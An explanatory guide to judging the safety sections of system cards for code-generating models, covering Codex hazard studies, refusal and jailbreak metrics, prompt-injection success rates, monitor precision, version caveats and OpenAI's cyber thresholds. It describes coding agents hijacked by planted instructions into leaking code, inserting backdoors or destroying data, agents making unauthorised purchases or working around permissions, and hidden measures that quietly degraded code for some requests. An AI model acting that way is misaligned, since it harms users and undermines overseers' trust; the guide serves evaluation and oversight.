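# Safety sections in system cards for code-generating AI models: what they contain and how to judge them

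## What a system card is and what code-generating models add to it

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes alongside a new model. It describes what the model can do, how staff and outside experts tested it for danger, which safeguards surround it, and why the company judged it fit for release. System cards vary widely in length. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which covers a version of GPT-5 for programmers, is seven pages long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Both companies' models write computer code. Machines execute code, unlike most other text, so a mistake or malicious instruction in it can do harm without any further human action.

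### From model card to system card

The model card is older than the system card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model attach a one- to two-page record, with nine suggested sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They were responding to commercial face-recognition systems' disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, errors that came to light only once the systems were in use. So they asked developers to break results down by group and to name the uses for which a model was unsuitable. Their two sample cards covered single-purpose models, one that detected smiles in photographs and one that detected toxic comments.

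Developers adopted the format but often left the harder sections blank. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. Developers completed the evaluation and limitations sections among the least often, according to a summary in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), an explainer from The AI Research Center.

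A second difficulty was that describing a single model may reveal little about the products that use it. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta pointed out that the same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and help recommend posts in another. Meta therefore made a prototype card for the whole system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. OpenAI used the name differently for GPT-4 in March 2023, and perhaps already for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, a date that Fakier tentatively gives in *System Cards Go Hard*. Besides describing the system, the GPT-4 card served to justify its release. It covered false statements, harmful content and hacking, among other dangers, and drew on tests by more than fifty outside experts. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, credits OpenAI with admitting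 in the card that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete.

System cards have no standard name. Google DeepMind publishes much the same material as a "model card", as Samadi notes, so readers have to identify such documents by their contents. Anthropic publishes a system card for each release and separate, periodic risk reports that cover all its models, so part of the argument for a model's safety may be in a different document from the test results.

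Mitchell and colleagues expected a mixed readership, from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and people a model's decisions affect. System cards have these readers and others. A company's head of security reads one before giving a coding agent access to the firm's private code. Safety researchers compare test methods across developers, journalists look for a citable account of the risks, and officials check whether the card complies with the law where publication is required. Volunteers read them too. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a 319-page card and concedes that one has to skip things at that length. The developer decides whether to release the model before any of these people read the card. Anthropic runs most of its tests in-house and says that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its launch decisions. Readers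 therefore have to judge the card as an account by the party that gains from the release.

### What OpenAI examined in 2021 and 2022

Researchers were writing about the hazards of code-generating models before those models had system cards. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, July 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public code from the hosting site GitHub. A production version powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper (2021), Codex solved 28.8% of the small exercises in a test called HumanEval, while the general-purpose GPT-3 solved none.

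Chen and colleagues named seven hazards: over-reliance by users, misalignment, bias, effects on jobs, security, energy use and legal questions. They called a model misaligned if it can do what the user wants but does something else. To test for this, they placed three solved examples before each of 158 problems. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, even when explicitly instructed to write correct code, and the gap was wider in larger models.

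Their security tests produced a mostly reassuring picture, for that model at that date:

- Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could supply parts of them.
- At finding flaws in software it did worse than even rudimentary scanning tools.
- It seldom suggested a dangerous software package, but it would complete the misspelled name of a fake one if the user had begun to type it.
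- Asked to set up encryption, it often chose settings that experts reject, such as RSA keys shorter than 2048 bits or a weak mode of the AES cipher known as ECB.

Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. They based this conclusion on prose descriptions. Of the four tests, only the encryption test came with a sample size (about 30,000 outputs) and a pass mark that outsiders could reuse. Its result was also the least reassuring, because larger models showed no clear improvement. The researchers took this as a sign that scale alone might not fix insecure code.

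A year later, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, applied a method from safety-critical engineering to Codex. The analyst rates each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Together, the two ratings form a risk index that determines who may accept the risk. In one example from their sample table, a programmer enters buggy code, Copilot adds more defects, and the finished product exposes its users. They rated this hazard 2B (critical and probable), an unacceptable risk that requires stopping operations until someone fixes the problem. They expected security scanning, targeted training and documentation of the model's limits to lower the rating to 2C, a risk that senior managers must decide to accept or reject. They would use red-teaming and human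 evaluation to check that these controls worked.

The table's numbers deserve little weight because Khlaaf and colleagues offered it as an illustration, estimated probabilities by judgement for lack of data, and left open how much each control lowers a rating. The layout is more useful today. A safety section could reasonably use the same columns: hazard, trigger, effect, rating, control, rating after the control, and how the developer verified the control. Their list of measures also already included much of what cards now describe, such as limits on the number of requests, filters on outputs, monitoring for unusual use, and a model card telling users how much expertise they need to tell right code from wrong.

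### Four risks to keep apart

"Cybersecurity risk" can mean several things in a system card, and the evidence for each is different.

A model can help an attacker find or exploit flaws in existing software. For example, an attacker could paste in the public source code of a shop's checkout page, ask where it is weak, and then ask for a program that exploits the weakness. The shop's own engineer would also start by asking where the code is weak, in order to fix it. Developers call such a question dual-use, and a model that refuses to answer it also denies help to the engineer.

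A model can also write a malicious program on request. For example, a jealous husband might ask for an app that hides on his wife's phone and copies her messages. He would not need to know anything about security or exploit a flaw in anyone's software.

A coding agent can harm its own user. It can do so by accident, as when it is told to free some disk space and deletes the only copy of a firm's invoices. It can also be hijacked, which happens when an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file and the agent reads and follows them. OpenAI lists three possible results of hijacking in its addendum: the agent leaks the user's code, inserts a hidden way in for an attacker, or destroys data.

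Finally, a model can write insecure code for an honest user. For example, a volunteer might ask for a membership page for a tennis club and get one that works but stores every password in readable form. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the request is harmless. Code-generating products have had this problem from the start. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 experiment in which about 40% of 1,689 programs from GitHub Copilot contained a weakness from a standard list of the 25 most dangerous.

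Good results on one of these risks are weak evidence about the others. A model that declines every request for spyware may still build the leaky membership page, and a model too weak to break into anything can still delete the invoices. A reader also won't find all four risks in one place. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card covers hacking ability in its cyber chapter, malicious requests and planted instructions under agentic safety, and agents that work around their permissions in the alignment assessment.

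### How a threshold leads to a safeguard

The larger developers decide how much protection a model needs using a safety framework, a standing policy written before they know how the model will perform. The framework defines capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which severe harm becomes realistic, and the safeguards required at each. The developer tests a new model against the thresholds, puts the matching safeguards in place, and reports the outcome in the system card. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model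 at the Critical level for hacking, and that the company had strengthened its protections accordingly. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI had slowed development while it did so. A developer may also apply safeguards without establishing that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it assumed that the model does and applied the safeguards. That assumption makes weak evidence about the threshold less of a concern and the quality of the safeguards more important.

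### The basic measures, with numbers

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Anthropic (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, 61 forbidden coding requests ten times each and reported the results on its Transparency Hub, a site with plain-language summaries of its system cards. The model refused 84.3% of the attempts. This rate is informative only alongside the rate at which the model helps with legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Haiku 5.5 assisted in 98.9% of 610 attempts at 61 sensitive but permitted requests.

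A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests in plain wording, but only 60 when a tester adds a certain text to each. The jailbreak gets the model to help with 38 more requests, and testers would call it universal because it works on so many.

In prompt injection, the hostile text comes from something the agent reads, and the user may be innocent. An attacker can usually try more than once, so an injection success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it covers. OpenAI's programming version of GPT-5 ignored 98% of the injected instructions in the company's test. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 26% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵). Anthropic used a different test and reports the chance of at least one success within fifteen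 attempts, which was 83.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% against Haiku 5.5.

In red-teaming, people or models deliberately try to make the safeguards fail. If ten testers find two jailbreaks in a combined 200 hours, that result does not estimate how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use. Finding none would show only that 200 hours of work by those testers was not enough to find one.

Recall and precision measure how well a monitor, the automated system that watches for misuse, identifies harmful sessions. Recall is the share of harmful sessions it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If 20 of 10,000 sessions are harmful and a monitor flags 100 sessions, including 18 of the harmful ones, its recall is 90% (18 of 20) and its precision is 18% (18 of 100). The monitor wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless sessions, but these outnumber harmful sessions by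 about 500 to one, so the other 82 flags fall on innocent users.

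## Establish which model and which documents the claims cover

Each of these figures describes one version of a model under one set of safeguards. A refusal rate of 98% is of little use to a buyer if the developer measured it on an early version, or with filters that the buyer's product lacks. Before trusting any number, a reviewer should note the model's exact name, the version tested, the safeguards running at the time, the other documents the card depends on, and the date of the copy they are reading. Most cards include this information, but rarely in one place.

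### Addenda that depend on an earlier card

The name "Codex" can mislead because OpenAI used it for a model in 2021 and has used it since 2025 for a coding agent that runs on a succession of models. OpenAI has covered several of those models in addenda to the system cards of general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) introduced codex-1, a version of o3 built for software engineering. An addendum to the GPT-5 card covered GPT-5-Codex four months later, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) covered GPT-5.2-Codex in December.

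The GPT-5-Codex addendum gives new results for refusals, jailbreaks and planted instructions, but no scores for hacking ability. OpenAI reports that the model improved significantly in cyber ranges and at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. The company's Safety Advisory Group still judged the model to be below the High threshold. Outsiders can't check that judgement using the addendum or the GPT-5 card, which OpenAI published a month earlier about the model that GPT-5-Codex improved on.

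OpenAI has a fair reason for keeping its addenda short. GPT-5-Codex is GPT-5 with extra training, which the company says emphasised a human-like coding style, and reprinting everything in the GPT-5 card would have buried the new results. But a short addendum still needs figures for whatever the extra training changed. The GPT-5-Codex addendum gives figures for planted instructions but not for hacking, where OpenAI itself reports a large change. The GPT-5.2-Codex addendum is better because it charts results for hacking tests and states each test's limitations.

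In the later addendum, OpenAI also explains candidly which results to ignore. It included its usual chat tests for consistency, but wrote that it did not think them "reflective of real-world risk" for a model meant for coding. GPT-5.2-Codex scored lower than its predecessor on a standard jailbreak test, and OpenAI accepted the drop because it did not expect anyone to use the model for conversation. That argument holds only as long as the model stays in coding products, and OpenAI has committed only to keeping it out of its own chat applications, not those of other developers.

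A general-purpose model's safeguards can also build on those of a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that the company's approach to hacking risk builds on the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also notes that there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so readers should compare the new model with GPT-5.2 Thinking. A reviewer may have to follow several such links to find either a test of the model in question or a stated reason why an older test still applies.

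### Snapshots and versions without safeguards

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, at various points in training, and test many of them. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested snapshots with safety training, "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final candidates for release. Some snapshots did better on biology and others on hacking, so Anthropic included all their scores in the internal report that informed its decision. The public card gives results for the final model unless it states otherwise, so its readers see less evidence than Anthropic's executives did.

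A helpful-only version is right for measuring ability, because when a model refuses to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it could. But the helpful-only version may differ from the released one in other ways. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming and some other tests for biological and chemical weapons on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare that snapshot with the final model but expected similar abilities. That is plausible, but running a few of the same tests on both versions would have supported it. A reviewer can ask for the same comparison when a card relies on an early snapshot for hacking results.

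Whether a test included safeguards outside the model matters just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal and jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters that surround it in use. It also reports results without those filters for two public tests of writing attack programs, including a perfect score on ExploitBench. But when the security company Gray Swan tested Astra against planted instructions, it used a version with safeguards enabled. Readers who assume the same setup across chapters will misread one of the results.

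| Version tested | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only snapshot | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals | What the released model will agree to do |
| Released model alone | How well safety training works without help | Whether filters and monitors would catch the failures |
| Released model with filters and monitors | What an ordinary user can get | What an attacker could get by evading the filters |
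| Model inside a named product | How it behaves under that product's instructions and permissions | How it behaves in another company's product |

A page of instructions can change how two models compare. OpenAI placed its models in simulated offices with email and sales software, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. With no further guidance, Astra caused them in 3.4% of cases and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 18.8%. OpenAI then added its products' default policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user. Astra's rate fell to 3.0% and Sol's to 8.0%. Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's without the policy and less than three times with it. The smaller ratio is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to upgrade, because the products use the policy by default.

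The model can also change after the card comes out. In a September 2025 update to its launch announcement (published in Chinese as *Codex 升級全新登場*, 2025), OpenAI said it would regularly update the snapshot behind GPT-5-Codex. The addendum dates from the launch, so anyone relying on it later needs to know which snapshot they are using and whether OpenAI repeated the tests.

### One model, two products

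Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Fable is the public product. Mythos is for vetted users, and the card describes its safeguards in three different ways. In the summary, Mythos has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable in biology and cybersecurity. In the introduction, vetted users can have certain safeguards relaxed, with those on hacking to follow "in the near future". In Section 1.4, on how Anthropic ran its tests, Mythos has no safeguards. Most likely, the name refers to the model without safeguards in the test results and to a product with some safeguards in the access programmes. If so, a security firm that gains access may get a version that declines tasks the tested version completed.

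Some customers use Mythos 5.1 without applying for it, because it powers Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Anthropic offers Claude Security to every customer on its Enterprise plan. A reviewer at a company that uses Claude Security needs the Mythos results for the scanner and the Fable results for the staff's general-purpose assistant.

The same model weights can produce different scores. TechSpot reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Chance variation may account for part of the gap, and the safeguards probably account for the rest. In the previous release, Fable 5, Anthropic's apps sent requests that triggered the filters to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On hacking tasks this happened so reliably that Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. A Fable score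 can therefore reflect the filters and a weaker substitute as well as the model itself.

The shared weights do allow some results to carry over. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for deception and cooperation with misuse, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. This inference is sound when Fable answers. When the substitute, Opus 4.8, answers, its own results apply, and Anthropic found them to be at a similar level. The inference would be riskier if the substitute behaved much worse.

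### Why scores rarely transfer between cards

In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones. The company changes its policies, test questions and automated graders. The card's figures for older models may also differ from those at launch, because OpenAI reran the tests on later versions of those models.

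Readers could easily draw the wrong conclusion by comparing results for planted instructions that come from different tests. In September 2025, GPT-5-Codex ignored 98% of the planted instructions in a set of attacks written for the Codex environment. A year later, OpenAI reported that Astra had raised robustness from 96.23% to 99.79% against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Because the tests differ, the three figures don't show that OpenAI's models became easier to hijack before they became harder. OpenAI has also retired two intermediate tests because recent models pass them almost every time.

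OpenAI has changed its hacking tests without renaming them. The GPT-5.2-Codex addendum lists the revisions made in 2025: a new cyber range in April, a rebuilt set of capture-the-flag challenges in July, an expansion of the range from two scenarios to five in August, and a further expansion and reorganisation in November. These revisions were sensible, since easy tests stop distinguishing between strong models, but "cyber range" refers to different tests in April and December.

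Comparisons within a single table are safer, though they can be lopsided too. For one of Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI used prompts that automated attackers had designed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models did badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. Half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which helps to show that Astra learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on. But the older models were still at a disadvantage, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

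Comparisons between companies need the most care. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other developers' models from those developers or from public leaderboards, and only sometimes runs the tests itself, so two columns in the same table may reflect different tools, time limits or numbers of attempts. The best evidence for a ranking comes from one outside tester running the same version of a test on both models. Gray Swan did this for two OpenAI models and estimated that attackers with fifteen attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

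### What change logs record

A system card can change after publication, and the better ones begin with a list of changes. The Claude 4 card had wrong figures for Claude Code Impossible Tasks, a test of how the model behaves when a programming task can't be done. Anthropic published the correct figures on 5 August 2025, in an addendum for the next model, Claude Opus 4.1, but didn't correct the original card until 2 September. For those four weeks, the two documents gave different results for the same test, and only someone who read both could have noticed.

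Other corrections fix material attributed to the wrong model. The day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. In June it found that several charts in the Fable 5 card, including two of coding results, were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Two weeks later it changed the summary's rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed chapter, so anyone who had read only the original summary would have got the wrong rating.

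One change to the Fable 5 card followed a change in the product. At launch, Anthropic described measures that would limit the model's effectiveness on requests to help build advanced language models, such as work on training pipelines. Unlike the safeguards on hacking, these measures would "not be visible to the user", so a programmer could have received poorer code without knowing why. Two days later, Anthropic replaced them with a filter that passes such requests to an Opus model, and its apps now notify the user when this happens. The change log describes the filter but does not mention that the earlier measures were hidden. A reader needs the original text to learn that, so anyone using a card to support a purchase or an audit has good reason to save a dated copy.

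OpenAI revised the Astra card three times in its first month. On 9 September 2026, six days after publication, it added a caution that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded, saying that this would reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and added an appendix with Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests. By the end of the month the page also covered GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and a line of agents called dots. A reference to the Astra card is therefore incomplete without a date and a chapter.

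OpenAI sometimes issues a second card instead of revising the first. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) accompanied a release to selected partners on 26 June, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. Both cover three models of different strength, so a reviewer has to check which model a claim covers as well as the date of the card.

A long change log is mildly reassuring, because it shows that someone is still checking the document. The lack of one doesn't mean the document is free of errors. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex addendum has no change log, but it wrongly states that the model outperforms o3 on all the baseline safety tests. In the table of results on the same page, GPT-5-Codex scores 0.945 for handling sexual content involving minors, and o3 scores 0.957, a small difference that may be noise.

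### When there is no card

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model with particular strengths in programming, without a system card. The news site eWeek reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* that, in OpenAI's own testing, the model scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. According to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, OpenAI explained the missing card by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of ability.

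In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson gave a fuller justification, citing OpenAI's safety framework. The framework focuses on severe harms and on releases that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing report addresses. This is a reasonable way to ration expert testing, because repeating tests for catastrophic misuse on a weaker model adds little if a stronger one has already passed them.

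The argument is much weaker for everyday risks such as insecure code and planted instructions, because you can't tell from a predecessor's results whether the new model is worse. SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, tested GPT-4.1 as a financial adviser under eleven security rules, using instructions written for GPT-4o. Over more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse. The testers got better results after spending four to five hours writing new instructions for GPT-4.1. The test involved no coding, and the old instructions put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage. But many customers would have had the same disadvantage, because OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as a successor to GPT-4o and they had good reason to reuse their existing instructions.

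OpenAI had also revised its framework, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models with additional training. In a post that CyberScoop quoted, Adler said that dropping a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it, but that he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped this one. OpenAI later opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with test results for models including GPT-4.1. A reviewer who finds no card should look for a similar page, then ask the developer which earlier assessment it is relying on and why that assessment still applies.

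### Open-weight coding models

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights. After that, they can't monitor how people use the model, withdraw it, or stop someone from removing its refusals with further training. Filters on the developer's website don't protect a company that runs the model on its own machines. The documents that come with the download therefore need to cover more than those for a hosted model, but they usually contain less.

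*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. The researchers searched each model's card for words associated with the risks in a US government guide to generative AI. They also checked for a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card of some kind, 425 had an explicit licence, 376 had safety-specific content and only 106 had a use policy. Words related to information security appeared in 288 cards.

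The amount of safety vocabulary in a card varied a good deal by developer, but the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have more, and those for Alibaba's Qwen models, almost a fifth of the sample, had less. Alibaba has a usage policy, but the Qwen cards and licences do not refer to it. Most Qwen models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that grants broad rights, which leaves the policy's legal force in doubt. DeepSeek attaches use restrictions to its main models. Its distilled models, smaller ones trained on a larger model's output, are released under the permissive MIT licence together with the terms of whichever model they started from.

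Counting words is a crude way to measure safety reporting, because one sentence warning that a model "may generate harmful content" would count, while a thorough set of tests in a separate technical report might not. Chae and colleagues also complain that the cards often give general warnings without explaining what anyone tested or under what conditions the model failed. Their figure of 75% for safety content is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of popular models whose cards contain useful safety information.

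A larger survey, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), found far less. It checked about 98,000 Hugging Face models for the entries in a standard inventory of a model's components. The field for a safety risk assessment was filled in for 9.76% of the models, and the field for technical limitations for 16.74%. Obscure models probably account for much of the difference from the other study. The survey's method may account for some of it too. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which suggests that its software missed information written as ordinary prose.

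A reviewer has to open the card, technical report and licence for the exact version of a coding model, because neither survey can settle what its current documents contain. Developers such as Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM) release new versions often, and Chae and colleagues found that DeepSeek's cards ranged from sparse to extensive. They propose a useful template for this review, which covers which other models influenced the training, including through their outputs, who carried out the safety training, and how the model behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. The influence of other models matters because a model trained on another's answers may have picked up its weaknesses as well as its habits of refusal. Companies that retrain and re-release a model also tend to lose the original safety information, so the card for a retrained model is seldom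 enough by itself.

Developers can argue against longer forms by citing research on nutrition labels and privacy notices, which suggests that compulsory disclosure often fails to inform people, costs money, and crowds out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that most readers of model cards are technical staff who can use the details, but they concede that a template should stay short. If a small team releases a free model, three test results with a clear explanation of the method would be more useful than forty completed fields.

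### Products built on another company's model

Cursor, a code editor, and GitHub Copilot both let programmers choose among models from several developers. The card for the chosen model covers only part of the product. The company that makes the editor writes the agent's standing instructions and decides which files and commands the agent can use and when it must ask for permission.

A safety document can describe protections that don't come with the model itself. The GPT-5-Codex addendum describes a sandbox, an enclosed environment that by default keeps the agent off the internet and limits its edits to the current project. The sandbox is part of OpenAI's Codex products. Eight days after publishing the addendum, OpenAI released the model through its programming interface, which other companies use to build products. Those companies get the model's safety training but have to build their own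 sandbox.

The same is true of Fable 5's substitute model. Anthropic's own apps automatically send blocked requests to Opus. The API by default returns a refusal with a reason, and the outside company chooses whether to show an error, try again or switch to another model. Two code editors that both advertise Fable 5 could therefore respond differently to the same request.

For these products, a reviewer should ask the vendor which model versions it uses, whether it can replace them without notice, and what it tested after combining them with its own instructions and tools. SplxAI found that instructions that had worked well with an older model gave much weaker protection with GPT-4.1, which is a reason to ask for new tests after every change of model. If the vendor has published no tests of its own, the model's card is still useful evidence about hacking ability and refusals, but it can't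 show whether the editor will stop the agent from deleting a customer's files.

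## Check what is reported about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities

The capability finding determines which safeguards a developer's framework requires, so a reviewer should read the hacking results first. If the developer underestimates the model's capabilities, the safeguards described later in the card may be too weak, even if they pass their own tests. In these results, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, an exploit is a working way of using it, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

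### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI defines its levels in words rather than test scores. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking on a larger scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with sensible protections in place, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

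OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card also defines two ways for a model to reach Critical. A model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity, without human help, in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

The High and Critical levels differ mainly in how well defended the target is and how much a person has to contribute. Suppose a gang with one skilled hacker can rob one small firm a month. With a High model, the same gang might rob fifty a month. With a Critical model, a gang with no hacker could rob a well-defended bank just by telling the model which bank to target.

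Words such as "reasonably" and "many" leave room for judgement. No score translates directly into a level, so a reviewer should look for the argument that connects the two.

### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. OpenAI applied the matching safeguards anyway because it could not rule the level out.

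The company had studied past incidents in which hacking did severe harm, and found that each had required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid detection. It chose a test for each of these skills and set a "canary threshold" for each test, a score that serves as an early warning. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the threshold on all three tests.

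OpenAI calls strong results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so failing any one of them rules out High, but passing all three does not confirm it. The tests could not confirm it because one way to reach High is to automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, and OpenAI concedes that its simulated networks did not yet include a hardened target with defences and monitoring that could interrupt an attack.

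Treating a model as High because it might be is sensible when wrongly assuming otherwise could let criminals use a dangerous model. It also let OpenAI add monitoring and access limits without first proving that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, though a dispute later arose over whether its framework required more. A reviewer shouldn't cite the card as proof that the model could do what the High definition describes.

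### The three tests and how OpenAI counts successes

| Test | Task | What the score counts | GPT-5.3-Codex | Limits OpenAI states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag, professional level | Retrieve a hidden string from a practice system or program | At least one success in 12 attempts, drawn from 16 runs | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex | Scripted attack paths and isolated skills, not a whole campaign |
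| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications | Success in a single attempt, averaged over three runs | 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex | Web applications only, not operating systems |
| Cyber range | Complete a multi-step attack on a simulated network | At least one success in 16 attempts | 12 of 15 scenarios | No active defenders, and less clutter than a real network |

As with planted instructions, the score depends heavily on the number of attempts. On the cyber range, a model that succeeds on only 5% of its attempts at a scenario has a 56% chance of passing it, because one success in 16 attempts is enough (1 − 0.95¹⁶). "12 of 15" therefore means that the model solved twelve scenarios at least once, and it may have failed most of its attempts at some of them.

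Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is reasonable when an attacker can retry without consequence, but it overstates the model's ability when a failed attempt alerts the victim. CVE-Bench fits the second case better because it scores single attempts, which is why OpenAI uses it to measure consistency. OpenAI used a demanding version that gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the application's source code.

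OpenAI's argument is also hardest to follow on the CVE-Bench result. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex missed High because it lacked operational consistency, yet the two models' scores are only three percentage points apart. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, because it had trouble setting up the rest, and ran each three times. Three points is therefore about three of 102 attempts, a gap that chance could easily produce. Either the pass mark fell within that gap, or the earlier judgement rested partly on something else. OpenAI mentions "other relevant evidence", but the card's text does not give the pass mark for any of the tests. A section like this should state the pass marks and when the company set them.

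### A worked example: recounting the cyber range

GPT-5.3-Codex showed its clearest improvement on the cyber range, so that table is worth checking. OpenAI lists 15 scenarios, four of them new, and marks each as a pass or a fail. The model passed 12 and failed CA/DNS Hijacking, EDR Evasion and Leaked Token. Its pass rate is therefore 80%, which matches the figure OpenAI reports.

The text below the table contradicts the table. OpenAI writes there that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the only earlier model to have solved any of those three scenarios, and that it solved only Leaked Token. In the table, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fails Leaked Token and GPT-5.2-Codex passes it. The printed rates help show which version is right.

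| Model | Passes in the table | Rate OpenAI prints | Rate if the text were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 of 15 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 of 15 | 53.33% | 47% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 15 | 80% | 80% |

The printed rates match the table, so the mistake is probably in the sentence. It suggests that nobody checked the sentence against the table before publication. It doesn't affect GPT-5.3-Codex's score or the decision to treat the model as High, and it isn't a sign that OpenAI misrecorded the runs or meant to mislead anyone. A reviewer who finds a mistake like this should recount the other totals and ask the developer to confirm the correct version.

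GPT-5.2 Thinking has no results for the four new scenarios, and its reported rate of 47% counts them as not passed. It passed 7 of the 11 scenarios for which it has results, or 64%. Readers who compare 47% with 80% will overestimate the improvement.

On the 11 older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine and GPT-5.2-Codex eight. On the four new ones, GPT-5.3-Codex passed two and the other two Codex models none. OpenAI fairly calls this "a clear step up", but GPT-5.3-Codex passed only three more scenarios in total than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

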